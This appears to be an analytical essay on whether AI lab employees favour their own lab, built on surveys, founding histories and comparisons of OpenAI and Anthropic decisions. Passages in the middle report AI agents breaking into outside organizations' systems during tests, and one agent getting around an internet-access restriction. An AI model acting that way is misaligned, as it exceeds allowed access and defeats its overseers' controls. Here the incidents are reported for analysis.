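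In 2011, Diels and colleagues reviewed 94 studies of genetically modified products. According to the Nature Institute's summary, studies whose authors had a financial or professional conflict of interest were more likely to favor the products, especially when the authors had ties to the industry. Companies may have influenced the conclusions, or they may have studied products they already had good reason to think were safe.

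Following toxicology students into their first jobs would show how much of the gap comes from selection, and the same method would work for new AI lab employees. If a funding agency awarded some grants by lottery, researchers could measure how much money influences judgments of risk. The surveys of toxicologists, nuclear scientists and nanotechnology experts used neither method.

### Surveys of AI researchers

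For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The researchers answered in autumn 2019, before Anthropic or xAI existed, so their opinions are now mainly of historical interest. They rated how much they would trust various organizations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organizations averaged above 2. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft were among the more trusted companies, and Facebook was the least trusted American technology company on the list.

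Zhang and colleagues also broke down trust in each company by whether respondents worked at a university or in industry. But each person rated only five randomly chosen organizations, so between 19 and 38 industry researchers rated each company. If the standard deviation of their answers was 0.9, each company's average among them could be off by 0.3 or 0.4 points in either direction.

A comparison between universities and industry could also miss strong favoritism toward one's own employer. If 30 industry researchers rated Google, perhaps six of them worked there. If those six trusted Google one point more than academics did, and the other 24 trusted it as much as academics did, the industry average would be only 0.2 points higher, too little to distinguish from chance. Some of the 24 might work for Google's competitors and trust it less than academics did, which would hide the favoritism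 completely.

The researchers' education offers a better example of how to look for favoritism. Those who had been undergraduates in China trusted Chinese technology companies more than those who had been undergraduates in the United States. They also trusted Western companies more, but the gap between their trust in Western and in Chinese companies was smaller than the US-educated group's (p < 0.001), so a general tendency to trust companies can't be the whole explanation. They may have favored companies from the country where they studied, or known more about them. Researchers could study lab staff the same way, by checking whether Anthropic's employees rate Anthropic further above OpenAI than OpenAI's employees do.

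In a more recent survey by the research group AI Impacts, 1,489 respondents put the chance of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment at 18 percent on average, with a median of 10 percent. The survey dates from December 2024 and the results came out in September 2026, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania. Only about a tenth of the people contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. SMARTmania gives only the overall figures, which don't show whether lab employees are more or less worried than academics.

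Some lab employees are very worried about AI. In interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research conducted with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, estimates of the chance of extinction ranged from at least 10 percent to about half. Palisade acknowledges that the 12 aren't representative. It found them through its own contacts, and safety teams were overrepresented. Still, their answers show that working for an AI company doesn't always make people think AI is safe, despite what the results from the chemical industry might suggest.

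AI might plausibly differ from chemicals. A chemical company loses customers if people believe its products cause cancer, while an AI lab can argue that the danger of AI is the reason careful people should build it. Selection may also work in the opposite direction, because some people join a lab's safety team out of alarm about AI. AI wouldn't be the only such case. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* describes surveys in which American nanotechnology scientists worried about the technology's effects on health and the environment, perhaps more than the public did.

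### The risk of AI and the risk from one's own lab

An estimate of the danger from AI in general doesn't reveal which lab a researcher considers most dangerous. Suppose an OpenAI researcher sees a 25 percent chance that OpenAI will be the first to build superhuman AI and a 75 percent chance that a rival will. If she thinks any lab that gets there would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, her overall estimate is also 20 percent. Favoritism or derogation would change it as follows:

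| Her attitude | Risk if OpenAI is first | Risk if a rival is first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats all labs alike | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Favors OpenAI | 10% | 20% | 17.5% |
| Favors OpenAI and derogates its rivals | 10% | 30% | 25% |

In the last row, her bias makes her *more* alarmed about AI than she would be if she treated all labs alike. If researchers at three other labs thought the same way about their own employers, all four would put the overall risk at 25 percent. A survey of only this number would show complete agreement, even though each researcher considered her own lab three times safer than its rivals.

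The surveys of toxicologists have the same limitation, because their questions were about chemicals in general, not whether an employer's products were safer than a competitor's. They are better evidence of how scientists judge an industry's dangers than of whether employees think their own company is more responsible than its rivals. To study that belief at AI labs, researchers would have to ask employees, for each lab, how likely a catastrophe would be if that lab were the first to build superhuman AI.

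The answers would also show why a researcher thinks her lab should keep building. If OpenAI stopped and its chance of being first passed to its rivals, a researcher who treats all labs alike would still expect a 20 percent risk. One who favors OpenAI and judges its rivals harshly would expect the risk to rise from 25 to 30 percent, so she would conclude that the world is safer with OpenAI in the race. But with one fewer competitor, the others might have more time to be careful. If that cut their risk from 30 to 24 percent, even she should want OpenAI to stop.

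## How AI labs describe their founding and their rivals

The belief that the world is safer with one's own lab in the race predates most of the labs. In a May 2015 email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. "If it's going to happen anyway," he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." Google had bought DeepMind the year before. OpenAI launched in December 2015, and people who fell out with its leaders later founded Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence.

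### What each lab found wrong with the last

OpenAI's founders objected to one corporation controlling the most powerful AI. In its launch post, OpenAI (2015) described a nonprofit that would "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest." The post doesn't mention Google, but Musk was blunter in private, writing in February 2016 that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy." At the trial in April 2026, he traced OpenAI's origins to Google co-founder Larry Page calling him a "specieist" (Fortune, 2026). If Musk remembers correctly, Page was accusing him of in-group favoritism, of unfairly favoring his own species.

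Anthropic's launch announcement promised "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and didn't criticize OpenAI (Anthropic, 2021). *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) reported that the founders had left after disagreements about OpenAI's direction, following a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. According to a March 2026 Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished, Dario Amodei wrote a memo during his last weeks at OpenAI in which he called it a "market" company, one that hoped to improve the world by selling products. A "public-good" company would study safety and deal with the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. He thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market.

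Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. He complained that OpenAI, which he had helped fund as a charity, had turned into a business. In a trial exhibit indexed by Tech Emails, he told Altman that he was "disturbed to see OpenAI with a $20B valuation" and called it "a bait and switch." OpenAI's founders answered in a post quoted by Fortune (2024) that Musk had supported raising billions and had tried to make the company part of Tesla. In 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit version of OpenAI, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company." He could accept one commercial plan and reject another without contradicting himself, but he seems to have minded a for-profit OpenAI less when he expected to run it.

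Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. In its launch statement, the company promised to protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. The statement named no other lab, but the promise suggests that Sutskever thought existing labs lacked this protection.

By then OpenAI was accused of the fault it had set out to avoid. Perhaps each group of founders overrated itself. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad terms, within three years. Five years later OpenAI was still setting up a new team to work on the problem. But the people who left may also have been right that their old lab had changed.

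OpenAI's founders also criticized their own side. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk, their most important donor, that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship," and that it would therefore be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead. Musk stopped funding them within minutes.

### Principle and grievance in the 2020 split

The Wall Street Journal interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic about why Amodei's group left OpenAI. Some of the disputes they described were about principle. In 2017, Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia or China would be close to treason and considered quitting.

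Other disputes were about power and credit. Amodei was angry to learn that Brockman and Altman were going to meet Barack Obama and hadn't told him. He and his sister Daniela, who co-led OpenAI's language-model project, kept Brockman off it. Altman later accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, which they denied. When Altman asked Amodei to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and couldn't work with Brockman.

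*Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, The Decoder's summary of the article, adds that plenty of evidence also supports the official explanation, that OpenAI wasn't taking safety seriously enough. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees said the main reasons were concern about safety and distrust of OpenAI's leaders, though some said personal conflict played a part.

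Personal motives are hard to separate from concerns about safety. Altman had promised Amodei that Brockman and Sutskever wouldn't be in charge. Amodei then learned Altman had also told those two they could fire him if he did a bad job. This was a personal grievance, but someone who thinks a chief executive makes conflicting promises also has a reason to doubt his promises about safety.

### The argument for building

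Anthropic has published the fullest version of the argument for building AI that one considers dangerous. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) calls it a "calculated bet." It depends on four premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not this lab builds it.
2. The outcome depends partly on who leads.
3. This lab is more careful than whoever would replace it.
4. Its presence doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit.

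Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that some safety methods work only on large models, and that the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. A lab near the front of AI development, even if it isn't in the lead, could study those dangers early and give governments evidence of them. It could also push competitors to match its precautions, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top."

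A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the last two premises. Suppose a lab has a 25 percent chance of being the first to build superhuman AI, and an impartial observer puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent if this lab is first and 24 percent if its replacement is. Having the lab in the race lowers the overall risk by a quarter of the 4-point difference, or 1 point. If the lab also speeds up the race, and this adds 2 points, the world would be safer without it.

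An employee who thinks her lab's risk is 14 percent instead of 20 calculates a benefit of 2.5 points and concludes that the lab should build. A colleague who agrees with the observer on everything except the faster race, which she thinks adds only half a point, reaches the same conclusion. Either mistake alone reverses the answer. But if the lab's risk is in fact 12 percent, the benefit is 3 points, and the staff are right that the lab should build.

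Identification should affect these two premises most, because they concern how good the lab is and how much harm it does. The first two don't flatter any particular lab. An employee of any lab who enjoys building AI may be too quick to call it inevitable.

### Evidence for the premises

In support of the first premise, Anthropic noted in a 2023 document that the computation used to train the largest models had grown about tenfold a year, that larger models were predictably better, and that training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope. These facts explain why companies want to build powerful AI, but they don't show that nobody can stop them. Anthropic also conceded that working on AI may have biased its expectation of rapid progress. Critics reply that the labs are making their own prediction come true. In November 2026, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters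 demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. Anthropic doesn't treat progress as unstoppable either, since it wrote in the same 2023 document that if safety turned out to be nearly impossible, it might put its efforts into "halting AI progress in the meantime."

Anthropic can support the second premise with its record on legislation. In a 2026 essay, Amodei says the company helped pass transparency laws in California and New York, and he calls for regulating AI models somewhat as the United States regulates airplanes. An advocacy group could have backed the same laws without building AI models, but legislators may pay more attention to a company that knows the technology firsthand and would have to follow the rules.

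Critics answer that any lab in the lead will face the same commercial pressure, so its founders' intentions hardly matter. Their best example is OpenAI. According to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, it promised a fifth of its computing power for safety research in 2023 and created a team to lead the work, but disbanded the team within a year. One case can't show that every lab would do the same. But if the critics are right, being more careful at the start helps much less than supporters of the argument assume.

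Evidence for the third premise is hard to compare because the labs emphasize different things. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched public sources and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3 percent of the four labs' estimated staff. Of these, 119 worked at Anthropic. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low but wouldn't give their own. The number of people working on safety also doesn't show how safe the models are.

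OpenAI's leaders put more weight on access. In February 2026, Altman wrote that OpenAI felt strongly about bringing AI to billions of people who can't pay for subscriptions, as Fortune (2026) reported. Tajfel and Turner would expect each company to choose a comparison that favors it. However, both goals are worthwhile, and the founders may have chosen them before they knew which company would do better on each.

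Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed." They could believe this and still think Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, because the risk from each company also depends on how likely it is to build superhuman AI first. Suppose Anthropic has a 50 percent chance of being first and would then have a 16 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a rival has a 20 percent chance of being first and would then have a 30 percent chance of causing one. Overall, Anthropic would have an 8 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 6 percent for the rival.

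On the fourth premise, Anthropic says it generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable, and that it held back the first version of Claude. Critics point out that its founders had led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI, and that GPT-3 encouraged other companies to build larger models. Holding Claude back didn't stop OpenAI from hurrying to release ChatGPT.

OpenAI had the same problem with Google's DeepMind, the competitor it was founded to counter. OpenAI published much of its early research, and in July 2017 Sutskever reported that DeepMind had directly used one of OpenAI's algorithms. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, warned Musk that a lab which published openly but couldn't seriously compete with Google "might in fact be making things worse." Nobody can observe a world without OpenAI or Anthropic, so neither the labs nor their critics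 can measure how much the two companies sped up the race. An employee who wants to believe that her lab had little effect can therefore do so without contradicting any measurement.

### How leaders talk about rivals

In the months before March 2026, Amodei told colleagues that OpenAI and other rivals were like tobacco companies knowingly selling a harmful product. According to the Wall Street Journal, Anthropic's brand strategy, as described internally, was to present the company as the "healthy alternative." Amodei compared the legal battle between Altman and Musk to Hitler fighting Stalin, and called Brockman's $25 million donation to a pro-Trump political group "evil." When OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon while Anthropic was in a dispute with the department, he called OpenAI "mendacious" on Anthropic's Slack.

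Calling Anthropic healthier could be ordinary favoritism, but saying its rivals knowingly sell something harmful is derogation unless the evidence supports it. Amodei's low opinion of Altman's honesty has some outside support. Former OpenAI directors testified they had removed Altman over his "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The Decoder notes that an internal investigation later cleared him.

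The tobacco comparison is awkward for Anthropic, which sells the same kind of product as OpenAI and says that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. In that comparison, Anthropic sells cigarettes with a better filter. The filter is still worth having if people are going to smoke anyway, and Amodei's argument for building AI uses the same reasoning.

The companies also attack each other in public. Anthropic's Super Bowl ads in February 2026 had the headlines "Deception," "Betrayal," "Treachery" and "Violation," and promised that Claude, unlike other AI products, would stay free of ads. Fortune (2026) called the campaign an obvious jab at OpenAI's plans to put ads in ChatGPT, but Daniela Amodei denied that it was about OpenAI. Altman called the ads "clearly dishonest" and suggested that OpenAI treats ordinary people better, saying that Anthropic "serves an expensive product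 to rich people."

In February 2023, Altman texted Musk that it hurt "when you publicly attack OpenAI." Musk apologized for the hurt but replied that "the fate of civilization is at stake," according to Fortune (2026). Altman's message closely resembles the questionnaire statement about taking criticism of one's organization as an insult. But he also had a practical reason to appeal to Musk's sympathy, because attacks from a powerful former partner could damage the company. Musk's reply shows how someone who believes enough is at stake can justify almost any attack on a rival, whether or not that belief is correct.

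Meta's leaders have had less need to argue that they should build AI because they would handle its dangers better than rivals such as Google. In 2016 a New York Times reporter told Musk's office that Mark Zuckerberg had called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical." Zuckerberg was doubting the danger itself, and an executive who doesn't expect a catastrophe has less reason to warn that his competitors will cause one. The remark is a decade old, though, and may not reflect what he thinks now.

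### The founding rival as a measuring stick

A lab founded as a safer alternative to OpenAI has to keep comparing itself with OpenAI to judge whether it has succeeded. Recruits learn to make the same comparison when they hear the founding story. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2025 without ever having worked with Sam Altman may still adopt the founders' opinion of him, along with their reasons for leaving OpenAI.

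Comparing a lab with its rival can set a low standard. Suppose OpenAI tests each model for ten weeks and Anthropic for twelve. If OpenAI cuts its testing to four weeks, Anthropic can cut its own to six and still be the more careful lab. Its staff could truthfully repeat the founding story while the company became much less careful. They would notice the decline sooner if they compared the six weeks with what an independent expert thought necessary.

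A competitor that takes customers can apparently displace a lab's founding rival. OpenAI's founders worried mostly about DeepMind, but by April 2026 OpenAI's chief revenue officer was reassuring its staff about Anthropic. Anthropic's preoccupation with OpenAI may last longer, because its founders had worked for the people they criticize, while Altman and Musk had never worked for Hassabis.

### Leaders' statements and employees' beliefs

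Three days before OpenAI published its launch statement, Musk told Altman that the statement's "whole point" was to attract top talent. If it worked, it brought in people who already agreed with it, so selection alone could explain why employees believe the founding story.

Employees may also believe their lab's founding story more literally than the founders do. OpenAI's launch post said the lab would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Less than a month later, Sutskever, the research director, wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly "for recruitment purposes," but that it would make sense to become less open as AGI approached. A researcher who joined because she believed in open science could have been more committed to it than Sutskever was.

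When leaders describe their employees' opinions, they may be telling an audience what it wants to hear. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits. He told Musk, the project's main backer, that the recruits felt great and were saying DeepMind didn't have "'do the right thing' on their side." About an hour earlier, he had suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The recruits may well have meant what they said, but Altman evidently didn't want to rely on that to keep them.

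Some of the same emails show staff disagreeing with their leaders. In January 2018 Altman reported that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about a plan to raise money through a cryptocurrency offering, which OpenAI soon dropped.

The surviving documents are also selective. Lawyers picked many of the OpenAI emails to help one side in court, and no lawsuit has exposed Google DeepMind's founding correspondence in the same way. Even published statements can be unreliable records. OpenAI's website now says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible," but *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces the launch post with that phrase ending "as is possible safely."

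Seven people founded Anthropic, which now has more than 5,000 employees. Some presumably share Amodei's opinion of OpenAI, while others may have friends at OpenAI, or may have joined Anthropic for the salary and thought little about the 2020 split.

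## How lab staff judge the same decision at home and at a rival

Some of Anthropic's employees may hold OpenAI to a stricter standard than they hold Anthropic, and OpenAI's staff may do the reverse. One way to check is to find two labs that made nearly the same decision and compare what each lab's staff said about both decisions.

If two rival labs each weakened a safety rule in the same month, a full comparison would need four judgments, with employees at each lab rating both decisions from 1 (indefensible) to 10 (fully justified).

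| | Anthropic's decision | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | 7 | 4 |
| OpenAI's staff | 5 | 6 |

Anthropic's staff rate their own lab's decision 3 points above OpenAI's, while OpenAI's staff rate Anthropic's decision 1 point below their own, so the two groups disagree by 4 points. If Anthropic's decision were better, that would raise its rating in both groups, so it couldn't explain why they disagree. But the 4-point gap doesn't show which group is biased. If an impartial judge would also put Anthropic's decision 3 points ahead, then Anthropic's staff are right and the whole gap comes from OpenAI's staff. The groups may also disagree because they know different facts or have different values.

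Someone with only the top row can't tell favoritism from a correct opinion that Anthropic made the better decision. Public statements about real decisions rarely fill even one row, and most come from executives and spokespeople, whose job is to defend the company.

### Loosened commitments

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy on dangerous models, reserving the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment. In 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to halt or withhold models if it couldn't guarantee proper safety measures in advance. According to Murgia, the company cited pressure from competitors and a lack of faith in unilateral pledges.

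Both labs made much the same argument, that a company can't be expected to hold back alone. An Anthropic researcher who thinks OpenAI gave in to competition but her own lab was being realistic would need to point to a relevant difference between the two decisions. One difference favors OpenAI, because it only allowed for a change that might never happen, while Anthropic withdrew a promise already in force. Another favors Anthropic, which had promised more. Counting broken promises penalizes the labs that promise the most, because a lab that never promises to pause can't break that promise.

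In May 2025, a month after OpenAI's revision, Anthropic also departed from an earlier promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in 2023 the company promised to define its fourth level of safety measures before it reached the third. It then released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The company had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF but didn't highlight it in its main list of revisions.

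The spokesperson's answer doesn't show whether Anthropic's researchers would have accepted the same explanation from OpenAI. If one of them had condemned OpenAI's revision in April and defended Anthropic's in May, that would suggest a double standard, but without such statements there is too little evidence to tell.

### Agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed later that month that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests.

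Dario Amodei discussed both labs' incidents in his September essay on slowing AI development. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he compared OpenAI's agents to a fanatically devoted collective that attacked targets nobody had given it. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same flaws might take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He called Anthropic's incidents similar but less serious and attributed them partly to imperfect filtering of broken training environments.

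Amodei described OpenAI's agents as if they had a bad character but gave a technical cause for what Anthropic's models did. People often excuse their own side this way. But Amodei could ask his engineers what had gone wrong at Anthropic, while for OpenAI he had to rely mostly on the agents' behavior, so his explanations might have differed even if he had been fair.

His claim that Anthropic's incidents were less serious also has some basis, because hundreds of agents working together are harder to stop than a few acting separately. But Anthropic's record was worse by the number of organizations breached. A fair judge would decide which measure matters more before finding out which lab each one favors.

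Amodei mentioned Anthropic's incidents when he could have left them out, and he used OpenAI's as a reason for the whole industry, including his own company, to slow down. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Sam Altman agreed on the need for pacing. He didn't respond by attacking Anthropic. The incidents did differ, and Amodei's remarks alone are too little evidence of a double standard. To complete the comparison, we would need to know how OpenAI's researchers judged Anthropic's incidents.

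### New models after a call to slow down

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article by Tech Trenches, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9. OpenAI kept going as well, and by late November its chart of its own models included GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model (thezvi, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

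Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast, so releasing a new model didn't contradict him. Anthropic was even more careful in the prospectus for its stock market listing. According to thezvi, it told investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines." A company can consistently support a limit for everyone without adopting it alone, but an Anthropic employee who accepts this defense should also accept it from OpenAI.

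In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei acknowledged that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. According to Tech Trenches, his main example was holding back Mythos from February to June 2026, which he thought had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead.

Release dates are a poor way to compare the two labs' restraint, because a company may have finished training a model before it called for a slowdown. A better comparison would start with a rule, such as allowing labs to release models they have already trained but not to start a larger training run. Anthropic's September release might comply with this rule, and so might GPT-6.2, depending on when OpenAI trained it. Without the training dates, or statements from staff who judged both labs' releases, we can't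 tell from this pair whether anyone applied a double standard.

### Safety steps by a rival

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work at the company with access similar to an employee's. They can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control, though the company can remove sensitive information. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, so he doesn't seem to have looked down on the idea.

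He may also have wanted OpenAI to look at least as careful as Anthropic. Amodei hopes for that kind of pressure. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi credits both labs with giving evaluators some access but says neither has given all the access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that when METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

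In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed how well the company's models had predicted text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. Labs usually keep this information secret. The measure is perplexity, or pretraining loss in its logarithmic form, and lower is better. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a recent model. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from about 37 percent to 47 percent.

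Pachocki proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on this measure, and not cross them until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. He admitted the figures would help competitors but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Altman called it the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

Anthropic's chief scientist answered twelve days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called Pachocki's article "a valuable contribution" and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He then argued that loss was a poor basis for a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures he used, which include a capability score from an index that Anthropic uses internally:

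| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. This is because reinforcement learning, a later stage of training through trial and error, can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure, or respond to a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue rewards in harmful ways.

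There are good reasons to take Kaplan's objection at face value, even though an Anthropic executive who wanted to belittle a rival's proposal might write the same thing. Pachocki had already conceded that his measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The blogger thezvi, who welcomed the publication and urged Anthropic to follow, made a similar objection. Kaplan also applied the argument to his own company. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.

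Both labs may still prefer rules that suit them. Kaplan favored a combination of measures that included embedded auditors and a waiting period before using a new model to develop its successor. Anthropic already had embedded evaluators and had adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. OpenAI proposed a limit on perplexity, which it had long used to track its own progress. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, suspects that OpenAI may expect this limit to help it competitively. Outsiders can't easily check because different labs' scores aren't directly comparable, as Microsoft's AI chief pointed out in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

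Anthropic had just gone public, and thezvi thought securities law might keep it from publishing its own figures until a quiet period ended on December 14. Without that explanation, its silence could easily have looked like disdain. Anthropic's first figures came in Kaplan's reply, ten days before that date.

### Two slowdowns and two essays

In an essay on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Amodei's essay also credited OpenAI's perplexity measure as a step toward a common way of measuring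 capability.

Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They recalled that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI," and complained of having to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. They didn't mention Anthropic's delay or its evaluators. They may have finished writing before Amodei announced the delay, but they had known about the evaluators since September.

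The two slowdowns are fairly comparable, since both labs held back their strongest models and said this was costly. But OpenAI's pause followed an incident in which an agent got around a restriction on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Altman and Brockman said only that the pause was for safety and security work. Someone who wanted to flatter OpenAI would leave out the incident, but so might someone writing a short policy essay.

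Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify Anthropic's delay, because they never saw the original schedule. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, so part of the November announcement wasn't new. However, the prospectus makes the delay more likely to be real, since a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. Outsiders have just as much difficulty checking how much OpenAI lost by pausing. An employee who dismisses the other lab's slowdown as publicity should be equally suspicious of her own lab's.

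Overall, the executives were more generous than we would expect if people constantly disparaged rival labs. Kaplan and Amodei praised a step by OpenAI, and Altman copied one by Anthropic. Altman and Brockman's silence about Anthropic's steps is weak evidence of favoritism. But all four are senior executives who were writing in public while their companies sought common standards, which gave them a reason to be polite. Earlier that year, Amodei had called OpenAI "mendacious" on Anthropic's internal Slack. Even in this pair, the best documented of the four, public statements reveal little about what ordinary researchers think.

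### Swapping the lab's name

A better test would give employees descriptions of decisions and change only the name of the lab. The sports experiments on leniency toward leaders worked in a similar way. For example, Anthropic researchers might read that a lab had shortened a safety test from six weeks to four after a competitor announced a new model. A third of them would read that the lab was Anthropic, a third that it was OpenAI, and a third would see no name. Everyone would rate the decision from 1 to 10.

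If the average was 6.5 for Anthropic, 5.5 for the unnamed lab and 5 for OpenAI, changing the name from OpenAI to Anthropic would raise the average by 1.5 points. One point of this would be leniency toward Anthropic, and the other half point would be harshness toward OpenAI. The names would be assigned at random, so if the groups were large enough, differences between the people in them could not explain a gap this large. Each person should judge a given decision under only one name, because someone who saw both would notice the purpose and try to be consistent.

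Detecting an effect as small as the average in the cooperation experiments (0.32 standard deviations) would take about 150 people per version, or 450 in total. Glass.ai found only 119 people working full time on safety at Anthropic, so each would have to judge several different decisions.

The four real pairs wouldn't work well in such a test because most employees would recognize them. Researchers could use obscure decisions or invented ones, as long as they told participants that some cases were fictional. Otherwise they might start a false rumor about a competitor.

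An employee may also use what she knows about the named lab to guess at facts missing from the description, such as which safeguards remained after the test was shortened, and she may be right. To check for this, half the participants could get a fuller description that lists the remaining safeguards and an independent reviewer's findings. If the 1.5-point gap disappeared, employees had probably been using the name to guess at the missing facts. If the gap stayed about the same, it would be much harder to explain without a double standard.

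Staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI should judge the same decisions. If both Anthropic's and OpenAI's employees were more lenient when they saw Anthropic's name, the lab's reputation might be the reason. If each group was more lenient toward its own lab, that would be the kind of favoritism Tajfel found among schoolboys. Embedded evaluators could run the test and keep the answers confidential, since they already work inside the labs and don't answer to the managers there.

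## Testimony from lab researchers who stayed and who left

Until somebody runs such a test, the main evidence of what ordinary researchers think of their labs is what they say, either while still employed or after resigning. Few wholly trust or wholly reject their lab, so sorting them into loyal and disloyal would lose most of what they said.

### Four ways to relate to an employer

In *Evidence toward an expanded model of organizational identification*, Kreiner and Ashforth (2004) surveyed 330 employed adults about four states an employee can be in. In *Validating Kreiner and Ashforth's Organizational Identification Measure in an Engineering Context*, Mullins, End and Carlin (2010) gave the questionnaire to employees of an American engineering company and printed a typical statement for each state.

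| State | What it means | Typical statement |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | She feels at one with the organization | "This organization's successes are my successes" |
| Disidentification | She defines herself as opposed to it | "I am embarrassed to be part of this organization" |
| Ambivalent identification | She embraces some parts of it and rejects others | "I have contradictory feelings about this organization" |
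| Neutral identification | She hardly cares either way | "I give little thought to the concerns of this organization" |

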